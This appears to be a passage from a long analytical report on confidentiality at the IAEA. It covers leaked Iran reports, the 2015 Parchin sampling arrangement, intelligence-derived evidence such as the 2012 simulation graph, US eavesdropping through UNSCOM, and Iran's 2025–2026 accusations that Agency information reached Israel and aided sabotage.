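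News agencies have usually described a report on Iran before the Board officially releases it. The Associated Press, for example, covered a confidential quarterly report on 12 November 2018, the day the Agency distributed it to governments (AP 2018).

AP had another confidential report on Iran by 4 June 2026, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The story quoted the Agency's admission that it could not give any information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also reported that inspectors had visited only one facility in Iran since the February report, the Bushehr power plant, from 1 to 3 June. Details of that inspection were in the news a day after it ended, before the Board had met to discuss the report.

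The Safeguards Implementation Report takes slightly longer to reach the press, but more of it gets out. The report for 2018 is dated 6 May 2019. On 10 May, Bloomberg ran a story about it, and the blog Arms Control Law posted the whole document, which Dan Joyner, who writes the blog, had received from "a friend" (*2018 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2019) reproduces the Bloomberg story). The report for 2019, dated 29 April 2020, was on the same blog by 12 May. *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (DJ, 2020) also offered an annex describing the facilities under safeguards worldwide.

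Bloomberg used the 2018 report to show how closely the IAEA was watching Iran. Inspectors had spent 1,867 person-days there that year and made more than three short-notice visits a month under the additional protocol. Four years of verification in Iran had cost about €85.5 million. The figures that the IAEA itself publicised in June were worldwide totals, including 183 short-notice visits. Anyone with both sets of figures could work out that Iran had received at least a fifth of those visits.

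Some of the exposed details concern states that attract much less attention. According to the summary of the 2019 report, the Agency could no longer conclude, for one country, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The summary did not name the country, but a reader had typed "LIBYA" beside the passage in the copy on the blog.

This shows that a figure is no longer reliably secret once the Director General puts it in a report, although none of the published information would have given a competitor a centrifuge design. If he ever reported the example plant's extra centrifuges to the Board, the owners should expect newspapers to report them that week.

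### The Parchin arrangement

The best-known leak of 2015 involved an arrangement between Iran and the Agency that was more closely held than a Board report. It concerned Parchin, an Iranian military complex where the Agency suspected that Iran had once tested high explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this and had refused inspectors access for years. In July 2015, as Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed a "Road-map" with the Agency for settling questions about its past. The published text (IAEA, 2015) mentions a "separate arrangement regarding the issue of Parchin" but does not give its terms.

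American senators wanted to read the arrangement before voting on the nuclear deal. Director General Yukiya Amano told members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had a legal duty to protect safeguards confidentiality, as he recounted in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators* (2015). In a letter of 11 August, Senator Lindsey Graham threatened to withhold voluntary American contributions to the Agency unless Congress got copies.

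On 19 August, AP reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at Parchin. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports* carries a version of the story. AP then published a full transcript, *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin*, which set out these steps:

- Iran would give the Agency photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns".
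- Iran would supply seven environmental samples from inside one building, and also take samples at two points outside the complex.
- The work would use Iran's authenticated equipment and the Agency's containers and seals, and the Agency would "ensure the technical authenticity" of it.
- The Director General and his head of safeguards would then visit as guests of the Iranian government, and the two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

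AP had reasonable but incomplete evidence that the text was real. Its source let it transcribe an unsigned draft but not keep it, and two anonymous officials said the draft matched the final agreement. The transcript begins by calling the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic, though the name is correct in the signature block, and a typing error could explain the difference. Neither Iran nor the Agency denied that the document was authentic, according to *After Parchin report, Iran threatens IAEA over 'leaks'* (Wilner, 2015).

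The fiercer argument was over what the text meant. An early version of AP's story, carried in Talking Points Memo's *Secret UN Deal Will Allow Iran To Inspect Alleged Nuclear Work Site*, suggested that Agency staff would be "reduced to monitoring Iranian personnel". Republicans in Congress accused the Agency of letting Iran inspect itself. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20* called this incorrect, and Hibbs and Shea (2015), in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*, saw no reason to doubt that the Agency's conclusions would be sound. But Olli Heinonen, who led the Agency's investigation of Iran until 2010, told AP he could think of no similar concession to any other country.

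In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) replied that such accounts "misrepresent" how the Agency would do its work. He called the arrangements technically sound and consistent with long-established practice. But he could not publish them because he had a duty to keep them secret, as he did for "hundreds of such arrangements" with other states.

The sampling took place in September, much as the transcript had described. Iranians took the samples under the inspectors' direction but without inspectors physically present, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. Amano and his head of safeguards visited a few days later, on 20 September. Amano noted in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015) that this was the Agency's first visit to that location.

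AP therefore seems to have had the right text, or something very close to it, but the claim that Iran would inspect itself left out the Agency's role in directing and checking the work. Amano's claim that the arrangement was established practice is harder to assess, because the other arrangements that might prove it are also secret. Confidentiality weakened his response to the coverage, since he could call it misleading but could not publish the final agreement for comparison.

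Iran objected to the leak itself. At a Board meeting on 25 August, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, called for the "utmost vigilance" in protecting confidential information and said Iran would not accept leaks by anyone. Amano's statement of 20 August had addressed the accuracy of the coverage but not how AP got the text. When Iran complained about a different leak the following year, the IAEA (2016) rejected any suggestion that it was responsible.

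### Governments or staff

The Agency can discipline an employee who gives a report to a journalist, but it has no comparable power over a diplomat. Paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement binds the Agency, not the governments that receive its papers. A diplomat who passes on a report may be breaking only their own country's rules, or may be acting on its instructions.

Governments are more likely than Agency staff to be the source of most leaked Board reports. The reports tend to appear in the press just after the Agency sends them to governments, whereas a staff member could leak a draft earlier. By then, hundreds of people outside the Secretariat have access, and some of their governments want the contents known. Even Iran, which has strong reasons to blame the Agency, wrote in 2021 that reports reached the media through GovAtom or member states with access to it.

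Governments pass other Board papers to reporters. In June 2026, Reuters saw an American draft resolution on Iran before the United States formally submitted it to the Board, according to a story published alongside Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. The United States had been showing the draft to other governments, so one of them probably supplied it.

The evidence about the Safeguards Implementation Report is weaker. Joyner (2018), in *2017 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, credited "a source in Vienna" who wanted more transparency. That description could fit an Agency employee as easily as a diplomat.

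The leak of the Parchin agreement is even harder to attribute. The Agency and Iran had the agreement, and the Agency had briefed the six powers on it. AP did not disclose which of them its sources worked for. Far fewer people had access to the agreement than to a Board report, which makes an Agency employee a more plausible source for this leak, but also an official of Iran or of one of the six powers. No one seems to have published findings from an investigation of this leak or of the leaked implementation reports.

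Iran also complained in 2021 that the UN Security Council, which received the Agency's reports on the nuclear deal, published them before the Board had decided to release them. If that is right, the reports became public through a second institution with its own practice on publication, rather than through a leak by an employee or diplomat.

### Whether the reports should be public

Iran's legal case against publication is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for the Board but does not mention the roughly 145 member states without a seat on it. The derestricted reports on Iran also contain much more than the agreed summaries that the paragraph permits. Iran's letter also quotes a technical annex to its safeguards agreement, under which the Agency may publish the amounts and types of nuclear material "in terms of effective kilograms".

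An effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a bomb. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent would count as 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. If the Agency combined all four bands in the November 2025 report, it would publish a single figure of about 180 effective kilograms. Readers could not tell from that figure how much of the uranium was close to weapon grade, which is what most of them wanted to know.

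Iran also cites the Board's 1997 confidentiality rules. According to Iran's letter, a state can ask the Agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the Agency then needs that state's consent to declassify it. The rules clearly protect a design questionnaire that the state submitted, but it is less clear that they cover a report the Director General wrote, even one that repeats the questionnaire's contents.

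Iran wants the Agency to mark these reports "confidential", leave out detailed results, send them only to Board members and publish them only with Iran's consent. Limiting them to the Board would partly restore an older practice, since some Board papers once went only to participants. But other member states may now attend the Board's meetings, and they could hardly follow a discussion of a report they had not read. Letting the inspected state block publication would be worse, because states with more to hide would do so more often.

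The security argument is more serious now than in 2005, when Iran first asked the Agency to consider the threat of armed attack while writing its reports. Around the end of 2020, Iran protested after Reuters used a confidential report to describe Iran's plans for new centrifuges in an underground plant at Natanz. Such details would help a government planning an attack, though a capable one would probably have other sources.

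Supporters of publication argue that nobody can judge the Agency's work from its conclusions alone. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, told McIntosh and Burr that he had once been shown an unpublished report on how often the Agency's cameras in one country were out of action. A government and its voters would want to know that when deciding whether to trust safeguards there. Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer, said that the Secretariat had repeatedly proposed releasing the whole Safeguards Implementation Report, and that she supported doing so. If her account is right, the obstacle to publication is the governments on the Board, not the Agency's staff.

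Publication can also help the inspected state. Joyner used the leaked 2017 report to argue that the Agency had begun to treat Iran more consistently, because the report placed Iran in the same category as 56 other countries whose evaluations were unfinished. Iran might have welcomed that comparison.

In 2016, after the nuclear deal had taken effect, Heinonen and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, complained that the latest report on Iran was too cryptic to show whether the country was complying, according to the Iran Times (2016). But the next month, Najafi demanded better protection for the information Iran shared.

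The critics have the better argument about inspection effort and costs. Publishing how many days inspectors spent in each state would do little commercial harm, and most of the figures for 2018 and 2019 are already online. But plant-level detail, such as the number of centrifuges in a hall, can help a competitor or an attacker, and the Board can often judge compliance without it. Since the Agency cannot control a report after circulating it, the Director General has to make that distinction while writing it.

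## Secret information supplied by other governments

Governments also send the Agency secrets about one another. One state might hand over a satellite photograph, a purchase order or a stolen document that suggests another state is hiding nuclear work. The Agency calls this third-party information and often has to conceal its source, even from the accused state.

### Why the Agency began to use intelligence

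Before 1991, the Agency mainly checked what states had declared. Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, spent the 1980s pursuing nuclear weapons in undeclared plants. Some governments strongly suspected this but did not tell the Agency, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997). Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them unlimited access to the country.

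The Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but Hans Blix, then the Director General, pointed out that inspectors had to know where to look and could not scour whole countries "in a blind search". In 1991, the Secretariat told the Board that it was using information that member states had collected through "national means", a diplomatic term that includes spy satellites and other intelligence. Some governments were uneasy about this because they thought the Agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions".

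In 1992, the Agency's own analysis indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The Agency also received satellite images that convinced the Board that the country probably had undeclared stores of nuclear waste. The Board took four days to back Blix's demand for a special inspection. North Korea refused the inspection, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The images were persuasive partly because they fitted a discrepancy that the Agency had itself measured.

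### How the Agency checks a tip

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the fullest public account of how the Agency handles third-party information. It is a restricted Board paper that is now online. The Director General wrote it because member states had asked for clarification of the "state-level concept", under which the Agency considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole.

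The paper defines third-party information as anything that a government, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. Some of it is fairly routine. Each year the Agency receives about 150 reports of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that a supplier turned down. By comparison, states send it about 700,000 entries in their accounting reports.

Specialist staff assess whether the information is credible, technically accurate and relevant to safeguards. The state evaluation group then compares it with everything else the Agency knows about the state. If the Agency decides to follow up, it always approaches the state concerned first. The IAEA writes that some third-party information has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility, but it gives no figures for either.

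Suppose a foreign government tells the Agency that the operator of the example enrichment plant has bought parts for 3,000 centrifuges beyond the 15,000 it declared. The government supplies a copy of the purchase order on condition that nobody outside the Agency sees it. The Agency can check the order against other states' export reports, buy satellite images of the site and send inspectors. If the inspectors count 18,000 centrifuges, the Agency has its own evidence and no longer needs the purchase order.

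This works less well for activities that leave little physical evidence. If the foreign government instead claims that the state's scientists have simulated a nuclear explosion on a computer, inspectors have no machines to count or dust to sample, so the document may be almost the only evidence.

### Keeping the accuser's secret

Once the Agency accepts a tip, it owes secrecy to two governments. It may have promised the supplier not to tell the accused state where the information came from, and paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids it to tell the supplier what inspectors found when they followed up the tip.

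Tariq Rauf, a former Agency official, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that governments that supply secret information ask the Agency to investigate but forbid it to share the information with the accused state, and often insist on anonymity as well. Their reasons are understandable, since a document can expose the person who stole it and a photograph can show how much detail a satellite captures. Mark Hibbs (2012) adds in *Intel Inside* that a government may degrade its evidence before handing it over, which makes the evidence harder to authenticate.

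If an accused state cannot see a document, it cannot point out that the signature is forged or that the equipment had an ordinary use. It can deny the accusation, but a guilty state would do the same. The rules entitle the state to inspection results but do not mention the intelligence that may have prompted the Agency's questions.

Secrecy also makes it easier to pass off a forgery. *A Graphic Distraction* (Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, WMD Junction) describes how the Agency received forged documents before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, concluded that the intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. The Agency detected the forgery that time, but Iraq had to rely on it to do so.

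Rauf says the Agency cannot independently verify intelligence. He thinks it can use intelligence as a reason to ask questions but needs further evidence before it does more. This rule is sensible and fits the Agency's practice of approaching the state first. But even questions can put a state in a difficult position. To disprove a claim about secret explosives tests, it may have to let foreigners into a military base, and refusing looks suspicious.

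Russia was the most prominent critic of the state-level concept while the Agency was developing it. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats called the approach "intelligence-driven" rather than "information-driven", the Agency's term. They feared that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, went further and told the Board that Western countries wanted to use safeguards to get into other states' national security affairs.

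In 2014, the IAEA replied that the concept would create no new obligations for states and would not change the types of information it used. It also stressed that most of its information came from states' own declarations and its own inspections. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because a single intelligence report can determine where inspectors go next, even if such reports are a small share of the IAEA's information.

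### The graph of a bomb

On 27 November 2012, the Associated Press published a leaked graph that seemed to support the critics. The graph, captioned in Farsi, showed the power and energy of a simulated nuclear explosion and peaked at just above 50 kilotons, more than three times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to CBS News' *AP: Diagram suggests Iran working on nuclear bomb*, it came from officials of "a country critical of Iran's atomic program". They wanted to strengthen the case for stopping Iran, and gave AP the graph on condition that it not name them or their country.

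The Agency had referred to calculations like these a year earlier, in its November 2011 report on Iran. It wrote that two member states had told it about modelling studies that Iran had allegedly conducted in 2008 and 2009. The Agency had seen the results, and it was unclear to it what use they had other than for a nuclear explosive. A diplomat whom AP considered neutral confirmed that the leaked graph was one of a series of graphs behind this passage, and said that member states' intelligence services had supplied the series.

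Butt and Dalnoki-Veress soon found a mistake. They called the graph either "slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". In WMD Junction, they acknowledged that changing the units would correct the error, but added that the power took about 130 nanoseconds to peak, around four times as long as in a realistic model.

David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, disagreed. He had told AP that the graph looked genuine, though he thought its author was trying "to understand the process" rather than planning a particular weapon. He later argued that its shape resembled a graph in a 1972 paper that used a Los Alamos computer code. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress replied that even an identical curve would not reveal who had made the graph. They were right on this point, because similar curves are easy to find. Thielmann's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* reproduces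 one from a US government handbook that anyone can buy, so either an Iranian scientist or a foreign forger could have started from it.

Hibbs thought the graph added nothing to the already plentiful evidence that Iran had worked on a weapon. He was more concerned about the leak's effect on the Agency. People he had spoken to persuaded him that the Agency had probably evaluated the graph before the leak, and that its staff had discussed whether it was genuine. Outsiders now had reason to wonder whether the Agency had been fooled by a document with an elementary mistake in it.

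Asked about the graph on 6 December, Yukiya Amano said, "I can't discuss this specific information", according to Common Dreams (2012). Hibbs considered this the right answer, but it left the Agency unable to defend itself. Its analysts may have noticed the mistake and given the graph little weight, or they may have had other documents that explained it. Amano could not have said so without confirming what was in the file.

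The leak also happened much as critics of "intelligence-driven safeguards" had feared. Someone gave the Agency a document in confidence, the Agency referred to it in a report, and officials with an interest in the outcome then gave it to a journalist. Western officials suspected Israel of this leak and several earlier ones, according to a Guardian story cited by Israel National News. The Israeli government did not reply to the Guardian's request for comment. In Vienna, Hibbs heard speculation that the leakers were Israeli or Western officials who wanted to prevent negotiations with Iran.

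If a supplier leaked the graph, it broke no Agency rule, because only the Agency has a duty to protect its sources. The Agency could trust that government less in future, but it has few governments to choose from. Diplomats told AP that Israel and the United States had supplied most of the intelligence in the Iran investigation.

Butt and Dalnoki-Veress wanted the Agency to leave out of its reports any evidence whose authenticity was in the slightest doubt. That rule would have kept the graph out of the 2011 report, but it would probably also exclude most intelligence, because suppliers rarely reveal enough about where a document came from. The Agency gave readers some warning by attributing the information to two member states and calling the studies "alleged". But the 2011 report helped to trigger new American and European sanctions, and Iran could hardly contest a calculation it had not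 seen. A better rule might be for the Agency to use unauthenticated documents as grounds for asking questions, and to rely on them in a report only when it has found other evidence that supports them.

### How the United States used UNSCOM

The best-documented case of a government using inspectors to spy involved the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was separate from the Agency and did not operate under safeguards agreements. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Agency was responsible for the nuclear part of the work, and the two bodies cooperated.

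UNSCOM depended heavily on governments, which funded it and lent it experts. It had no budget within the UN system and relied on contributions, especially from the United States, according to a New York Times report archived by Global Policy Forum. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, said in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999) that about 40 states had assisted it and that Security Council resolutions required states to help.

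Iraq gave UNSCOM good reason to ask for intelligence. Butler recalled that an American U-2 aircraft had photographed about 100 heavy trucks in the desert after they left a site where inspectors expected to find weapons materials. When UNSCOM asked about the trucks, Iraq said there had been none.

Press reports in early 1999 said that the United States had run two eavesdropping operations. UNSCOM knew about one, which it had requested. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the security services thought to be hiding the weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the parts of the intercepted messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

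The same security services also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the material that the United States kept could be very useful for other purposes. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that it had helped Washington choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. A White House spokesman denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change Iraq's government, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

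The other operation was worse for UNSCOM. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that the interception was unrelated to UNSCOM's task and that the Americans reportedly did it without UNSCOM's knowledge.

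The White House and the State Department would not comment directly on the report. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had not known of such an operation. Butler told Scoblic that others had made a credible case that someone might have added "an extra circuit", but that he could not know what people had done behind his back. He did admit knowing of a more ordinary abuse, in which some of his staff from countries other than the United States had been passing UNSCOM's assessments to their own governments.

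Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, before the spying reports appeared, but the reports made UNSCOM harder to save. Russia was calling for UNSCOM to be abolished, and in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. By then, Butler had announced that he would not seek another term.

The Agency has some of the same weaknesses, because it relies on seconded staff and on equipment from governments, such as the American enrichment monitor. Encrypting an instrument's data would not stop its builder from adding a hidden transmitter. Letting the inspected state take the equipment apart would reassure it, but would also give it a chance to tamper with the measurements.

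### Whether the tips are worth the suspicion

The IAEA missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s, when governments did not share their suspicions with it, and did better in North Korea, when they shared their images. In 2009, American intelligence revealed that Iran had secretly built an enrichment plant at Fordo. The IAEA also writes that evaluating all its information about states has allowed it, "in a number of cases", to detect nuclear material and activities that the states should have declared. It does not say how many of these discoveries depended on intelligence.

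Intelligence agencies did much worse in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body that followed UNSCOM, at the time. He told Pomper and Kerr, in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that his inspectors had visited many sites suggested by intelligence agencies but found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. American forces did no better at the remaining sites.

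That record is stronger evidence against the tips than against giving them to inspectors. Blix's team could visit a building and report that it contained nothing, which was useful even to people who distrusted the United States. Nobody could check the graph that way. Tips seem to help most when they name a place inspectors can visit or a quantity they can measure.

The eavesdropping in Iraq had fewer known results. UNSCOM destroyed many weapons, but Blix said it had hardly ever found truly concealed ones, because Iraq had generally declared either the weapons or the sites. He also said that UNSCOM had destroyed the vast majority of the weapons by the end of 1994, before the technicians hid their antennas.

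An inspectorate can look like an agent of the governments that give it intelligence, even when it does nothing wrong. Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks after the Agency issued a report on 31 May 2025, and some observers assumed that the report was the basis for the attack. Rauf calls this interpretation inaccurate, but it is easy to believe because the Agency accepts Western intelligence and, Iran claims, has let information reach Israel.

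Blix thought UNMOVIC had shown that inspectors could accept help from intelligence agencies and still be independent of them. Staying independent is easier if information flows only from governments to inspectors. A government that gives inspectors an address learns little in return, as long as they keep their findings to themselves. But if it installs their listening equipment, it hears everything first and decides what to pass on. The Agency should refuse that kind of help, even if it means missing some information.

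## Iran's dispute with the Agency over leaked and stolen information

The Agency says that Iran obtained confidential Agency papers. Iran says that the Agency has let Iranian secrets reach Israel, and that saboteurs have used leaked information against Iranian plants. Neither side has published proof. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged plants since June 2025.

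### Agency papers in Iranian hands

In November 2024, the Board requested a report on Iran's undeclared nuclear work, which the Director General sent on 31 May 2025. In it, the Agency wrote that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The documents included questions that the Agency meant to ask in upcoming inspections, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The Agency did not explain how Iran had got the documents.

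A state could gain a lot from seeing such questions in advance. Suppose inspectors have found uranium in the dust of a warehouse and plan to ask who rented it, what the containers there held and where the trucks took them. A government that reads the list a month early can make sure its officials all give the same answers, and can clear out the next building before inspectors ask to see it. The inspectors might then trust the answers because they match, not knowing that they were rehearsed. Most confidentiality rules protect a state's secrets from outsiders, but an inspectorate must also keep some of its own information from the state it inspects.

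It is not obvious which rule Iran would have broken. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 binds only the Agency. Inspectors' papers are inviolable, so copying them from a visiting inspector's luggage would be a breach, but it is less clear whether accepting papers that somebody else stole would be one too. The Agency complained about Iran's "spirit of collaboration", which is not really a legal charge.

Rafael Grossi, the Director General, repeated the accusation at a press conference on 9 June. He said the matter dated back "a few years" and the Agency had determined "with all clarity" that Iranian authorities held Agency documents. It is unclear whether he meant that Iran got the documents a few years ago or that the Agency found out then. A journalist asked whether the documents were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the Agency. Grossi said no, and added that the Agency receives documents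 from member states and also makes its own assessments. If the documents Iran held included any from other governments, Iran had obtained those governments' confidential information too.

Iran had already replied in a letter of 3 June, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the passage slanderous, complained that the Agency had presented no proof, and said the matter would stay on its agenda until the Agency withdrew the accusation. Iran did not explicitly deny that its officials had ever held the papers, although the word "slanderous" implies a denial.

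The Agency is probably right that Iran had some of its documents. It depends on its reputation for secrecy, so it has little reason to invent a failure to keep its own secrets. Press reports of an earlier case, in which confidential Agency papers reached Iranian officials, also support the claim, though they may describe the same episode. But outsiders cannot check the evidence, which the Agency itself described as "conclusive".

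How the papers got out affects what needs fixing. They could have come from a hacker, a disloyal employee, a traveller who was careless with a laptop, or a member government. A government seems less likely than it does for the leaked Board reports, because the Secretariat has no obvious reason to tell diplomats what its inspectors will ask. The Agency's own staff, computers and luggage therefore seem more likely sources. The Agency does not appear to have said publicly whether it investigated them.

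The finding also played little part in the Board's 12 June vote that Iran was in non-compliance. Reuters reported that the four Western governments behind the resolution based it on other failings described in the report.

### The claim that the Agency informed Israel

In its letter of 3 June, Iran complained that the Agency's main assessments came entirely from Israeli documents, some of them forged, and that Israel was an enemy that had sabotaged Iran and assassinated its nuclear scientists. Iran did not accuse the Agency in the letter of giving Israel those scientists' names or any other information.

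Within days, Iranian media were making a much more serious charge. Iranian state television and then the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, announced that Iran had seized thousands of pages about Israel's nuclear programme. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* reports that they offered no evidence. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that the material seemed to concern Soreq, a research centre near Tel Aviv that the Agency inspects. He had seen only press reports and received no official communication, so his remark is weak evidence that Iran had obtained something and no evidence of what it contained about the Agency.

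Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, then quoted unnamed sources who said the documents showed "complete coordination" between the Agency and Israel. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, the sources said someone had secretly given Israel classified letters that Iran had sent to the Agency. The Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first batch of documents overnight, around the time the Board was voting on non-compliance. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in that batch.

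Ynetnews describes the published papers as mostly the private correspondence of Israel's former envoy to the Agency. She had been discussing a university panel in November 2020 on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. In one email, she worried about sitting beside an academic who would talk about Israel's nuclear programme while she, as an official, had to ignore it. None of the papers appeared to deal directly with Grossi.

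Ynetnews is an Israeli outlet and has an interest in playing down the documents. But Iran wrote the letters it says Israel received, so it could easily prove Ynetnews wrong by publishing one of the Israeli copies beside its own original. It does not seem to have done so. Even a genuine copy would not show who supplied it, since Israel has its own ways of getting Iranian papers. In 2018, Israel announced that it had taken out of Iran what Benjamin Netanyahu called a "half ton" of documents about the country's nuclear programme.

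Israel also learns a good deal about Iran without secret help from the Agency, because as a member state it receives the Director General's reports, which summarise some of Iran's letters. An Israeli official who quoted one of those letters might therefore have read about it in a report. The reports would not explain it if Israel had a full design questionnaire or an unabridged letter, and proof that it had either would be much more serious for the Agency.

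The Agency could not have given Israel targeting coordinates for at least one plant, the new one at Isfahan, because it did not know the plant's precise location.

Iran also complains about what Grossi says in public, and this complaint is easier to check. Its mission in Vienna protested that his remarks about the location of Iran's nuclear material and plants disclosed safeguards information without authorisation, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. The mission said this violated the safeguards agreement and the Statute, and might make the Agency legally responsible.

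This complaint at least concerns something Grossi did openly, and paragraph 5 makes no exception for interviews. Whether he broke the rule depends on what he said and where he learned it. Repeating facts from a report the Board has already released does little further harm, but naming a tunnel that Iran had declared in confidence could do more. If he was only guessing where Iran had moved its uranium after the bombing, he was not passing on a declaration, because by November 2025 Iran had still not made the required one. Even so, a guess by the head of the Agency could interest someone choosing targets.

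Senior Iranian officials have continued to make the broader accusation. On 6 November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Nine days later, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks of Agency reports to Western media. He called the leaks a "structural and intentional flaw" in how the Agency is run, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

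Baghaei was right that the reports leak. On 13 November, Reuters had seen a confidential report on Iran the same day the Agency issued it. But calling the leaks "intentional" goes beyond the evidence, because they could have come from member governments, which have the reports and a motive to leak them. Neither Fars's sources nor the published emails establish that the alleged transfers to Israel took place. The Agency does not seem to have answered Fars in detail. It would have trouble doing so, because it would have to open its files to someone else to prove that a letter never left them.

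### The claim about sabotage

On 8 September 2026, the day before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Iran said that confidentiality breaches at the Agency had exposed sensitive information that was later used to help sabotage plants under safeguards. IRNA, Iran's state news agency, reported the claim in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), a one-sentence item that doesn't identify the information or the plants.

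Leaked Agency information could have helped saboteurs, since newspapers have published plant-level details from Agency reports and a saboteur would presumably read them. To prove that it did, Iran would have to identify a detail the saboteurs relied on, show that it came from the Agency, and rule out other sources. The operator, its contractors and its foreign suppliers all know more about a plant's weak points than the Agency does, and an accounting report might show which building holds the most uranium but not which cable a saboteur would need to cut.

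Iran had already blamed sabotage for man-made uranium particles that inspectors had detected at two sites, Varamin and Turquzabad. In its letter of June 2025, it said that its security authorities had found clues that saboteurs contaminated the sites, and that it could supply supporting documents "in due course". The Agency wrote in November 2025 that Iran had not engaged with it on these unresolved questions since the previous quarterly report.

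That gives other governments a reason to ask for documents before they accept the 2026 sabotage claim. The claim could still be true, since saboteurs might well have attacked plants they had no part in contaminating. The Agency does not appear to have replied to it publicly, and for now it remains an assertion.

### How inspectors lost access

In its June letter, Iran had cited the Agency's work in the country as proof of its cooperation. Inspectors carried out 493 inspections in Iran during 2024, which took 1,260 person-days. Iran took these figures from the restricted part of the Safeguards Implementation Report, and the letter was for general distribution. The figures mainly concerned Iran itself, so it disclosed little confidential information about anyone else.

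Inspections stopped because of the bombing. The IAEA recounted in November 2025 that it had suspended its work when Israel attacked on 13 June, and that by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency only afterwards, on 2 July.

Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He proposed that Iran submit a special report on its enriched uranium and new design questionnaires for the damaged plants. He also offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns, as long as they were consistent with the agreement. On 30 July, the Agency reminded Iran that its goal was to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, which meant its check of the stock was already overdue.

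Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo. Under it, Iran would report on the damaged plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and the Agency would keep giving advance notice of inspections at undamaged ones. The two sides would also review the inspection approach for each plant.

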